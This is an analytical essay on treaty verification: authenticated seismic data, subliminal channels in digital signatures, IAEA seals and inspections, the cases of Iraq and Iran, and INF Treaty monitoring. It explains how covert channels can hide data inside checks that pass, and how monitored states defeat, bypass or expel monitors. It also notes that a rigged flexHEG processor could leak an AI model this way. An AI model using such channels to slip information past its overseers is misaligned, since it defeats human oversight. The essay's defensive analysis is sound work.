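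The builder might still have hidden something in the package. Several proposals had one side build multiple packages and the other take some of them apart, much as the second party in Aumann and Lindell's protocol opens garbled circuits to check them. The check works only if the people dismantling the packages can recognise a hidden function, which is much harder in a chip than in a steel tube.

Simmons's 1988 solution joins two or more authentication channels in a chain, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. Suppose a station contains three signing units, one each from the Americans, the Soviets and a neutral country. The American unit signs the data, the Soviet unit signs the result, and the neutral unit signs that. A forger needs all three keys. If the Soviets later publish their key and claim that anybody could have made the record, the other two signatures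 remain valid. The Americans cannot fake a record of a Soviet test either, because they lack the Soviet key.

An outsider who believes that at least one of the three parties has kept its key safe can accept the record as genuine. This helps deterrence, because a government that can persuade its allies of a violation can impose a larger loss on the cheat than it could by just leaving the treaty. The certificates in *Calling Out Cheaters* serve the same purpose.

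Simmons called the result a complete technical solution, which is fair for authenticating the data but not for interpreting them. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, the United States cited problems with verification when it refused to resume the talks in 1982, and it also suspected that the Soviets had broken an earlier limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests. The American seismologist Lynn Sykes thought they had not. The dispute was over how to estimate the size of an explosion from its seismic signal, and three signatures on the record would not have settled it.

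Explosions were also harder to tell from earthquakes than theory suggested. According to one theory, explosions would give the stronger signal at high frequencies. Sandia compared a Nevada test with an earthquake of about the same magnitude, some 20 km away, and found the opposite, with only the earthquake standing out from the background noise above 20 Hz. A verifier relying on the theory might have accused an honest host based on authentic data.

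### A secret inside a valid signature

Simmons found that public-key methods did not assure the host, as they had seemed to, that only the agreed data was leaving. He discovered this while looking at a different plan, in which the Americans were the hosts. In 1978, according to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

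ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells the plan for trucks to move 100 missiles and dummy loads among 1,000 silos, so that a surprise attack would have to hit every silo. A sealed unit in each silo, with Soviet-supplied cryptography, would detect whether a missile was there and sign its answer. Moscow should then receive at most 100 answers of "missile". One reader of the blog doubted the background, because SALT II did not require cuts in Minuteman missiles, and suggested that Simmons had confused them with the later MX, but the cryptographic problem is the same for either missile.

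The danger was that a unit might reveal which silo it was in. Ten bits would be enough, since they can take 1,024 values. The Americans would read every answer before passing it on, so the bits could not be hidden in the message, but Simmons realised that the signature could carry them.

In a toy version, the number 4 stands for "missile", and a valid signature is any number below 15 whose square leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. The valid signatures are 2, 7, 8 and 13. The square of 8, for example, is 64, which is four times 15 with 4 left over. An American who checks the signature will find it correct whichever of the four the unit sends. But the unit and Moscow can agree beforehand that 2 means 00, 7 means 01, 8 means 10 and 13 means 11. Each report then carries two hidden bits, so five reports from the same silo are enough to identify it.

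Simmons called this a subliminal channel. The host can see every message without knowing that the channel exists. In a real system the numbers have hundreds of digits, and he showed that under reasonable conditions detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher. At first each signature could hide only a couple of bits, but by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits per signature.

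The sender may not need a specially designed signature scheme. Many signature methods use a fresh random number each time, which changes the signature without affecting its validity. In *The Newton Channel*, Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues describe a device that tries random numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature match the hidden message. This takes about a thousand tries, which a computer can do easily.

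A seismic station would have been an even better place to hide a channel than a silo, because it signs data so often. With one hidden bit in each one-second block, it could have sent 86,400 bits a day, enough for about 1,800 words. The host therefore had to treat a monitoring device it had allowed onto its own territory as a possible adversary.

According to ScienceBlogs, America's National Security Agency accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The remedy in *Nuclear Command and Control* is a signature method such as RSA that uses no random number. Each message then has only one valid signature, so the device cannot hide information in its choice of signature. It could still signal by varying the timing of its messages, but the host can prevent this by releasing them at fixed intervals. Changing the signature method does not stop the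 device from hiding bits in the last digits of its measurements, where they would look like noise. To guard against this, the host would have to compare the readings with those of its own seismometer or rely on dismantling sample packages.

Cost, not the flaw, stopped the missile shuffle from going ahead. The flaw still matters for hardware that signs statements about secrets. For instance, a flexHEG guarantee processor is supposed to confirm facts about an AI model without revealing the model, but a rigged one could leak parts of the model through signatures that pass every check.

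### The test-ban network in 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force because several of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Most of its monitoring network is already running. *A new look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* puts the full network at 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The National Academies count 170 seismic stations, 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, and 11 that detect sound in the oceans. The other 60 detect infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear.

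In this network, unlike the 1970s plan, the host state normally runs the station itself. Its technicians hold the keys and open the cabinets to make repairs, so their legitimate work would often disable a package that erased its secrets whenever it was disturbed. The stations rely on tamper evidence instead. Switches on vaults and equipment housings detect when someone opens them, and the station reports this along with its measurements.

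The stations also sign their data digitally. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. With so many members, this was almost the only option, because a secret key shared among more than 180 governments would not stay secret, whereas all of them can use the same public key. The place where the data are signed also matters. If a central building signs for a group of sensors several kilometres away, someone can alter the data on the cable before they are signed.

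Digital signatures are weaker evidence that data is genuine when the host runs the station than they would have been if the equipment were sealed in a borehole the host couldn't open. Stations in other countries give better protection, because a host that altered its record of an explosion would have to explain why its neighbours' instruments recorded something different. Subliminal channels are also a smaller worry, because the host operates the equipment and can choose and inspect it.

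A host can more easily switch a station off than falsify its data. The effect on the network depends on the size of the explosion. Suppose six seismic stations are near enough to help, at least three must detect an explosion to locate it, and the host controls two of the six. If each station has a 90% chance of detecting the explosion, independently of the others, the network locates it 99.9% of the time with all six stations and 95% of the time if the host switches off its two. For a smaller explosion that each station has only a 50% chance of detecting, the network's chance of locating it falls from 66% to 31%. Switching off stations therefore helps the host most with small or muffled tests, which the Americans had wanted stations inside the Soviet Union to detect.

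Switching a station off also attracts attention, though stations fail for ordinary reasons too. If each of the 170 stations were out of action 5% of the time, eight or nine would be silent on a typical day, and one more silent station would prove nothing. Two neighbouring stations would both be silent by chance only 0.25% of the time, unless they shared a power supply or a data link.

Something like this happened in August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile range on the White Sea released radioactivity. Within days, several Russian stations that sample the air stopped sending data. Their operators blamed communication and network problems, and a Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. Seismic and infrasound stations in the network had already registered the blast, but the missing air data might have shown what had exploded. The treaty allows on-site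 inspections to settle doubts about a possible nuclear test, but only once it has entered into force.

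## Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq's hidden programme

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA calls these checks safeguards. As with the test-ban stations, the inspected state owns the site and has it to itself most of the time. In 2022 the IAEA had about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, so it relies heavily on seals and cameras between visits.

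Until 1991, IAEA inspections concentrated on material declared by states. Iraq passed these inspections while building a secret weapons programme, and the IAEA then had to look for undeclared material too. Iran has since openly restricted inspections and removed monitoring equipment, which neither better seals nor wider searches can prevent.

### How much, how soon and how likely

The IAEA aims to deter states from misusing nuclear material "through the risk of early detection", according to its safeguards glossary. It calls the strength of this deterrent "essentially non-quantifiable" but expects it to grow with the chance of detection.

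The IAEA therefore has to decide how much material matters and how early detection must come. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The conversion time is how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. Both depend on the type of material. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

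| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as pure unirradiated compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, in fuel that has been in a reactor | The same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built its workshops and practised with substitute materials, and they leave out transport and final assembly. Inspectors have traditionally checked unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, used reactor fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium once a year. A state that starts with metal could therefore finish the weapon parts between two monthly visits, so the threat of early detection is weakest for the most dangerous material.

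For random inspections, the IAEA commonly sets the target probability of detection at 20%, 50% or 90%. By the deterrence formula p > G/(G + L), a 20% chance of detection deters a state only if it would lose more than four times as much from exposure as it could gain from cheating. At 90%, a loss of more than a ninth of the gain is enough. The IAEA generally keeps the false-alarm rate of its statistical tests to about 1%.

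### Accounts and samples

Safeguards start with bookkeeping. A plant's operator adds the nuclear material that arrived during a period to the opening stock, subtracts what left, and compares the result with a physical inventory. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, even when no material has been diverted, because every measurement has some error.

In a large plant that handles powders and liquids, this error can hide a diversion. Suppose 1,000 kg of plutonium passes through in a period and the error in the balance has a standard deviation of 5 kg. To keep false alarms to 1%, inspectors can raise an alarm only if more than 11.6 kg appears to be missing. A plant that diverted 8 kg, one significant quantity, would set off the alarm only 23% of the time.

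Sealed containers are easier to check because inspectors can count them and measure a random sample. To choose the sample size, the IAEA uses a close relative of the sampling formula derived earlier:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable probability of missing a diversion, and D is the number of containers a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity.

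Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty four to obtain 8 kg, so D is 4. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container (β = 0.1), inspectors must measure 88. They must measure 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance.

The state could instead take 40 g from every container. Each container in the sample would then be only 2% short, which a quick test might miss. The IAEA therefore divides its sample between quick tests that detect an empty container and slower ones that detect a small shortfall. Seals also make this harder, because the state would have to open 200 of them without leaving a trace, compared with four if it emptied whole containers.

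### How seals and cameras reveal tampering

A seal reveals tampering only if an inspector later reads it correctly. In 2021 the IAEA verified about 27,900 seals, or roughly 100 per inspector.

The metal cap seal, which dates from the 1960s, is the oldest type still in use. The inspector threads a wire through the container's fastening and closes its ends inside a copper and brass cap, which is about the size of a coin and has unique markings on the inside. IAEA's *Small device big effect* explains that the inspector later examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to Vienna. Staff there compare the markings with images from before installation. This takes longer than checking a seal on the spot, which matters when the conversion time is only a week or two.

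Inspectors can check newer seals on site. The COBRA seal uses a cable of many optical fibres. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the cable produces a pattern that the inspector can photograph and compare with the original. The IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology* describes a successor to the metal cap seal that has patterns etched into its parts and is checked with a hand-held reader. The IAEA planned to expand the new seal's use from 2023 and eventually replace all the metal caps.

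The most elaborate is an electronic seal called EOSS. According to a 2011 IAEA handbook, it sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records when the loop opens and closes. If anyone opens or drills into the housing, the seal erases the keys it uses to authenticate its messages. EOSS is therefore tamper-responding, like the enclosures researchers have proposed for AI chips. But in a false alarm the IAEA loses only a seal and the owner loses no plutonium, so the designers can make EOSS sensitive.

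The IAEA uses cameras where seals won't work, such as at a pond where operators regularly move used fuel. It sets them to take pictures often enough to catch any moving item at least twice, which shows its direction. The cameras authenticate their images, so nobody can substitute others on the way to Vienna. But authentication does not protect the scene in front of the lens, and the handbook mentions a laser rangefinder, then under development, for detecting interference there. Even without tampering, a power cut that puts out the lights can make the record inconclusive.

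Where material is hard to reach, the IAEA often uses two devices that do not share a weakness. For example, it says that COBRA seals, which are optical, typically accompany metal cap seals. A state that has learned to forge metal caps would still have to defeat the optical seal.

Seals sometimes break by accident, and operators may have to remove them in an emergency. The IAEA therefore does not treat a broken seal as proof of theft. It measures the material to determine whether any is missing.

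### The attacks at Los Alamos

From the early 1990s, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to defeat as many kinds of seal as it could find. In *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2005) defines defeating a seal as removing it and resealing the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without detection.

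Johnston and Garcia report in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that their team defeated all 94 of the seals it studied, both passive and electronic. By 2010 the team had examined 244 kinds of seal, about a fifth of which had a role in nuclear safeguards. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives defeat times from three seconds to two hours, with an average of four minutes. Price was a poor guide to security, since each extra dollar spent on a seal added less than a second to the average defeat time.

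Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, add that at least 20 of the seals were in use for nuclear purposes. The team quickly defeated all of these with simple, widely available tools, and the electronic seals were often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones. The paper does not name the seals, and the IAEA has independent experts assess the weaknesses of every sealing system it authorises. The result is still worrying for treaty monitoring, because a state has far more skill and money than a thief, and more time alone with the seal.

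Many of the remedies are procedural. Johnston and colleagues recommend surprise inspections and keeping used seal parts for examination. They also warn that inspectors sometimes only watch while the operator's staff attach a seal, which lets the staff pretend to close it or swap it for another. Inspectors are also a risk, and in 2005 the team criticised the IAEA for doing little or no background checking on its employees, who have to judge whether a seal is intact.

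The team also proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret that disappears when someone opens the container. Ordinary seals store evidence of an intrusion, which the intruder can erase or hide. The team's prototype, the Time Trap, uses parts that cost less than $8 and contains a different secret code for every minute. When someone opens the container, the seal shows the time and the code for that minute, and erases all the later codes. An intruder who resets or replaces the seal cannot know which code it should show when the inspector arrives. The inspector also has to report the code, which shows that she made the check.

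*Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006) argues that there is no best seal, and that the right choice depends on the adversary and the consequences of failure, among other things. Johnston also rejected the conclusion that seals are useless because somebody can defeat them.

Imperfect seals can still deter a state. In the store of 200 containers, a state that wants 8 kg of plutonium has to defeat four seals. If inspectors examine every seal and each forgery independently has a 90% chance of passing, all four pass only 66% of the time, leaving a 34% chance of exposure. That is enough to deter a state that would lose twice as much if exposed as it could gain if undetected. The seals would not deter a state that had a method of forgery that worked every time.

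### What Iraq hid

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA safeguards. In the 1980s inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year, and found the declared reactor fuel where it was supposed to be. In other buildings there, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. They relied mainly on calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the United States had used for its first uranium bomb and later abandoned. Iraq was installing them on an industrial scale at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and planned a second plant at Ash Sharqat. It was also developing centrifuges with help from German engineers.

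The IAEA learned the extent of this programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its means of making nuclear weapons and gave inspectors much wider powers. In June an inspection team photographed trucks leaving a military site with calutron parts while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

Perfect seals on the declared fuel would not have revealed Iraq's hidden programme, because it used uranium that Iraq had never declared. If inspectors had a 90% chance of detecting a theft from the declared stock but only a 5% chance of discovering a secret plant, Iraq could choose the plant and face only a 5% chance of being caught. Better seals would not have raised that chance, because they only help detect theft from the declared stock.

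Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all the nuclear material in the country, declared or not. But the IAEA had organised its work around declared sites, and its inspectors did not normally enter the neighbouring buildings.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq secretly began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel for a single bomb, which it admitted only in 1995. Inspectors found the fuel in place in November 1990, but they visited only twice a year, so their next visit was months away. The IAEA estimates that turning such uranium in irradiated fuel into metal bomb components takes one to three months. Inspectors could have learned from seals that the fuel was gone, but perhaps only after Iraq had extracted the uranium. Allied bombing in January 1991 stopped the plan.

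### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 this led to the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can adopt in addition to its existing safeguards agreement.

Under the protocol, a state must declare much more, including its uranium mines, research related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to enter such a building at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. This would have mattered at Tuwaitha, where inspectors were a short walk from undeclared work.

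The protocol also lets inspectors take environmental samples at places they choose, to look for undeclared activity. An inspector wipes a surface with a very clean cotton cloth, and a laboratory examines individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The particles can show that someone has handled uranium enriched beyond the declared level. They may remain in a building even after the state has moved all its machines out.

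Because the method is so sensitive, it can also raise false alarms. Inspectors can carry particles between sites on their clothes, so they wipe their hands and clothing before they start. Imported equipment can carry particles too. In 2003, inspectors found highly enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuge equipment, and later evidence largely supported Iran's explanation that the uranium had come with second-hand parts from abroad.

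Even with these measures, a few hundred inspectors cannot search a whole country. They need a reason to suspect a location before they can sample it, such as satellite images, trade records or another government's intelligence. The protocol allows sampling over a wide area, but only after the IAEA's Board of Governors has approved the procedures. A state can also decline to adopt the protocol, and a state with a secret plant has a strong reason to decline.

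The protocol also changed how the IAEA treats honest states. If the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared activity, it can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use and may then reduce some inspections at declared plants. It plans inspections by analysing the technical routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, without judging whether the state intends to. This is fairer than ranking governments by how much the IAEA trusts them, but it leaves out how much a state fears exposure, which largely determines whether a detection probability of 20% or 50% is enough.

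### How Iran closed the door

Iran had built undeclared sites. Opponents of the government exposed the Natanz enrichment plant in 2002, and Iran acknowledged a second plant, Fordow, in 2009. A 2015 nuclear agreement gave inspectors unusually wide access, including cameras where Iran made centrifuge parts. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the agreement's extra monitoring. Cameras continued recording for a time, but Iran kept the recordings.

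The restrictions gave Iran something to bargain with. Western governments dropped a planned rebuke in September 2021 after Iran agreed to prolong some of the monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*. When the IAEA's Board did criticise Iran in June 2022, Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment, and the agency could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran had made.

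Inspectors could still check declared uranium. In November 2024 the IAEA said the plants at Natanz and Fordow were under regular inspection. Inspectors at Natanz would probably have noticed if a large amount of uranium went missing, but without the cameras in the workshops they could not rule out that Iran was setting centrifuges aside for a secret plant.

The larger break came in June 2025. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an unofficial Persian text of an IAEA report, sets out the sequence. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material at several undeclared locations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's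 president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran has since refused to let inspectors back into the bombed sites, although it had not expelled them.

Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran declared the agreement dead on 20 November, the day the IAEA Board passed another resolution against it. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but no other facility. The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council the same month.

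The main gap in the IAEA's knowledge concerns Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%. The agency last estimated the stock at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA cannot establish how much of it remains, in what form or where. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing started.

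By November 2026 the IAEA and Iran were no closer to agreeing on new inspections. The IAEA proposed gradual technical steps towards them. Iran answered that it could not discuss monitoring under military threat, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026).

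### Tampering, going round and expelling

A state can escape a monitor by tampering with it, bypassing it or expelling it, and stronger tamper protection helps only against tampering. A state that forges a seal wants inspectors to keep trusting the seal, so a better seal or a second device raises the state's risk of exposure. Iraq's calutron programme bypassed the seals and left them intact, just as a muffled nuclear test leaves a seismic station working correctly. Inspectors need wider access, environmental samples and outside information to find such a programme.

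A state can openly oppose inspectors and still want to hide what it is doing with its nuclear material. Iran, for example, has refused access publicly while being secretive about its uranium and denying that it wants a bomb. When a state expels a monitor, everyone knows at once, but it is hard to find out what the state does afterwards. The IAEA's glossary lists obstructing inspectors among the ways of concealing a diversion, and an intact seal is of little use if nobody can read it.

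A refusal to allow inspection is also ambiguous. Suppose other governments think there is a 30% chance that a state has diverted material, and that it would certainly refuse inspection if it had. If an innocent state would refuse only 10% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of diversion to 81%. After an attack, an innocent state might refuse 80% of the time, for fear that inspectors' reports would help the attacker choose targets. A refusal would then raise the probability only to 35%. The strikes on Iran have therefore made its refusal weaker evidence of diversion.

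The best technical protection against the expulsion of inspectors is to limit what a state has when they leave. The IAEA estimates that a prepared state would need 3 to 12 months to turn low-enriched uranium into weapon parts, but only one to three weeks if it started with a pure compound of highly enriched uranium, such as the gas in which Iran kept its 60% stock. Iran may need longer, because these estimates assume working facilities and many of its plants have been damaged by bombing. But by November 2026, inspectors had been away from the stock for 17 months. Extra time helps only if other governments use it, and they can find it hard to respond even to a proven violation, as the history of the INF Treaty shows.

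Seals could become useful again if the inspectors return. A metal cap seal needs no power, and an intact one could show that a container had stayed closed throughout. The main batteries in an EOSS seal last about two years, so a seal serviced in June 2025 would need new batteries around June 2027 unless it had external power. A broken seal would be harder to interpret because a bomb could have broken it, and inspectors would have to measure whatever was left.

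## The INF Treaty and the problem of what follows detection

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty gave each side far more access to the other's missile bases than any earlier agreement had, and by May 1991 both had destroyed every missile they had declared. About 15 years later, according to the United States, Russia began secretly developing a new missile that the treaty banned. American intelligence noticed suspicious activity, but Russia still deployed the missile some eight years later. The treaty's history therefore tests the idea that the risk of detection deters cheating.

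### What the inspectors could see

*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 2019), an official American history, puts the number of missiles covered by the treaty at about 2,700. The Soviet Union had to open 130 sites to inspectors and the United States 31, and the treaty allowed more than 340 inspections in its first full year. An earlier European agreement on military exercises had led to only five inspections in 1987.

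| Type of inspection | When | What inspectors did | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July and August 1988 | Counted and measured what each side had declared | 114 American, 31 Soviet |
| Elimination | 1988 to 1991 | Watched the other side destroy its missiles | Covered about 2,700 missiles |
| Short-notice | 1988 to 2001 | Checked that no missiles had secretly returned to declared sites | 60 by each side in the first three years |
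| Portal monitoring | 1988 to 2001 | Checked vehicles leaving one missile plant in each country | Up to 30 resident inspectors at each plant |

Teams of up to ten inspectors flew to an agreed airport and didn't name the site they wanted to see until they had landed. The hosts then had nine hours to take them there. The baseline teams recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Special teams also measured a randomly chosen missile of each type, so that later inspectors would know the exact dimensions of, for example, an SS-20, the three-warhead Soviet missile that had most worried Western Europe.

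Inspectors watching the eliminations needed these measurements because a host could otherwise destroy a dummy and keep the real missile. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes an early elimination at the Kapustin Yar test range, which he attended as head of the American inspection agency. The Soviets opened both ends of the canister so that his team could measure the missile inside.

Identifying missiles was harder at Votkinsk, a Soviet plant near the Urals that had assembled SS-20s and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. American inspectors could not enter the plant, but they lived outside its gate and could check any railcar large and heavy enough to hold an SS-20. Soviet inspectors had a similar post outside a former rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah, where they checked any cargo more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across, according to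 the Federation of American Scientists.

The two Soviet missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 20 cm longer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans installed an X-ray machine called CargoScan to show the difference through the canister wall. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile and have the Soviets open its canister.

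Eight openings alone would have been a weak check. Suppose the plant shipped 80 canisters a year and eight of them held SS-20s. Inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have a 59% chance of finding at least one SS-20. If only one canister held an SS-20, the chance would be 10%. The X-ray machine could scan every canister.

At bases where SS-25s had replaced SS-20s, inspectors counted the warheads instead. The SS-25 carried one and the SS-20 three, so the neutrons coming through the canister formed a different pattern. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that inspectors compared each reading with an earlier one from a known missile. If the two differed by more than 50%, the host had to open the canister. Inspectors could also have one randomly chosen canister opened, whatever the readings.

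The worst dispute at Votkinsk came in March 1990, when the Soviets objected to the operating procedures for CargoScan and sent three missiles out without letting the Americans X-ray them. They did open one canister, and an inspector's account in The Moscow Times (2015) describes shining flashlights along the missile and seeing three stages, which indicated an SS-25. The American secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart, experts from both capitals met at the plant, and by the end of the month the machine was working under revised procedures, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A protest was probably enough because the Soviet government was then negotiating START, a larger treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and had a good deal to lose from a lasting quarrel.

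### Why a ban is easier to check than a limit

Seeing a single missile proves a violation if the treaty bans the missile, but not if it allows 500. To check a limit of 500, the verifier has to estimate the size of the whole force, and if its estimates are typically 10% out, it cannot reliably tell 500 missiles from 550. If the treaty instead bans the missile and the host hides 50, a verifier with a 1% chance each year of spotting any particular one has about a 39% chance of spotting at least one within the year.

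A ban also removes the legal activity that could hide illegal missiles. A state allowed to keep 500 missiles will test them, train crews and maintain bases, and it can use the same crews and bases for 50 illegal ones. Under a ban, any such activity is suspicious. Mobile missiles are especially hard to count. Ranger (1987), in *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty*, quotes a CIA forecast of "only very modest improvements" in counting them even with on-site inspection.

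These advantages depend on recognising the banned missile. The INF Treaty banned cruise missiles launched from the ground but allowed the same missiles on ships and aircraft. A test flight of 2,000 km could therefore be a violation or a legal test, depending on where the state meant to base the missile.

### How much a verifier must detect

A week after the signing, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, explained the American standard in a speech preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He argued that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond.

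Nitze admitted that the Soviets might hide some missiles. But they could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, and without those things the missiles would have little military value. If the Soviets had hidden 20 SS-20s, their 60 warheads would have added 1% to the 6,000 long-range warheads that START was expected to leave each side. Finding every missile would have required inspections anywhere at any time, and Nitze did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right in the United States. He accepted that START would need broader inspections, because it would limit numbers instead of banning missiles.

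Some people in Washington distrusted the Soviet figures. In February 1988 the *New York City Tribune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the defence secretary had asked the head of military intelligence to lower his estimate of the SS-20 force. The Soviets had declared about 650 missiles and eventually destroyed 654. If the intelligence chief's original estimate was right, the treaty depended heavily on Nitze's argument that hidden missiles would be of little use.

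Robin Ranger, of the conservative Heritage Foundation, wanted the United States to insist on strict compliance with every term. Under his plan, the United States would stop destroying its own missiles unless the president certified Soviet compliance and two-thirds of the Senate agreed. He argued that small violations grow when nobody responds. In the 1930s the British admiralty accepted German assurances about the size of new warships, and the battleship *Bismarck* turned out to be 20% over the agreed limit. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* similarly rejects the idea that violations are irrelevant if they bring little advantage. A government that may ignore insignificant violations will also be tempted to call an awkward violation insignificant.

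Nitze's standard was the more practical guide to how many inspections to demand, since no affordable system could have found one canister hidden in the Soviet Union. Ranger's concern applies more to what a government does after it finds a breach, because even a small one can show that a state no longer intends to comply.

### The 9M729

On-site inspections ended in May 2001 under the treaty's terms. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty vulnerable to violation. After that, each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

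*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* gives the American account of what happened next. Russia began secretly developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The treaty let states test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if they meant to base it on ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either test alone might have passed as legal, but together they showed that Russia had a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. This inference holds only if both tests used the same missile, and Coats did not say how the United States knew they did.

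The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* dates the first American suspicions to 2008. The government began to tell members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. Russia reportedly deployed the missile in December 2016.

When the United States accused Russia in 2014, it neither named the missile nor gave any evidence publicly. In private it told Russia more, including the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. An American official first named the missile in public in November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*, and Coats described the tests a year later. The government had reason to be cautious, because evidence that convinces the public may also show a cheat what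 to hide next time. Coats said that Russia kept asking for more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. Simmons's design for seismic stations avoided this problem, since anyone could check a record that several governments had signed. In the INF dispute, outsiders had to trust American intelligence. NATO's defence ministers trusted it and urged Russia to return to compliance.

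Russia denied any violation throughout. It acknowledged the missile's existence only after the United States had published its name, and then claimed that the missile could not reach 500 km. A deputy foreign minister said that it had flown less than 480 km in a test at maximum range in September 2017. But a short flight does not prove that a missile cannot fly farther, since its operator can load less fuel or end the flight early. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and said that the missile was longer than an earlier model only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away, and the Americans argued that seeing the canister could not establish how far the missile flew.

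Russia also accused the United States of violations. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) lists Russia's complaints about armed drones, the target missiles used in missile-defence tests, and the Mk-41 launchers at American land-based missile-defence sites. The launcher complaint was the most serious, because American warships use the Mk-41 to fire cruise missiles. Coats called the accusations false. Even so, they could help Russia by giving other governments a reason to think both sides were at fault.

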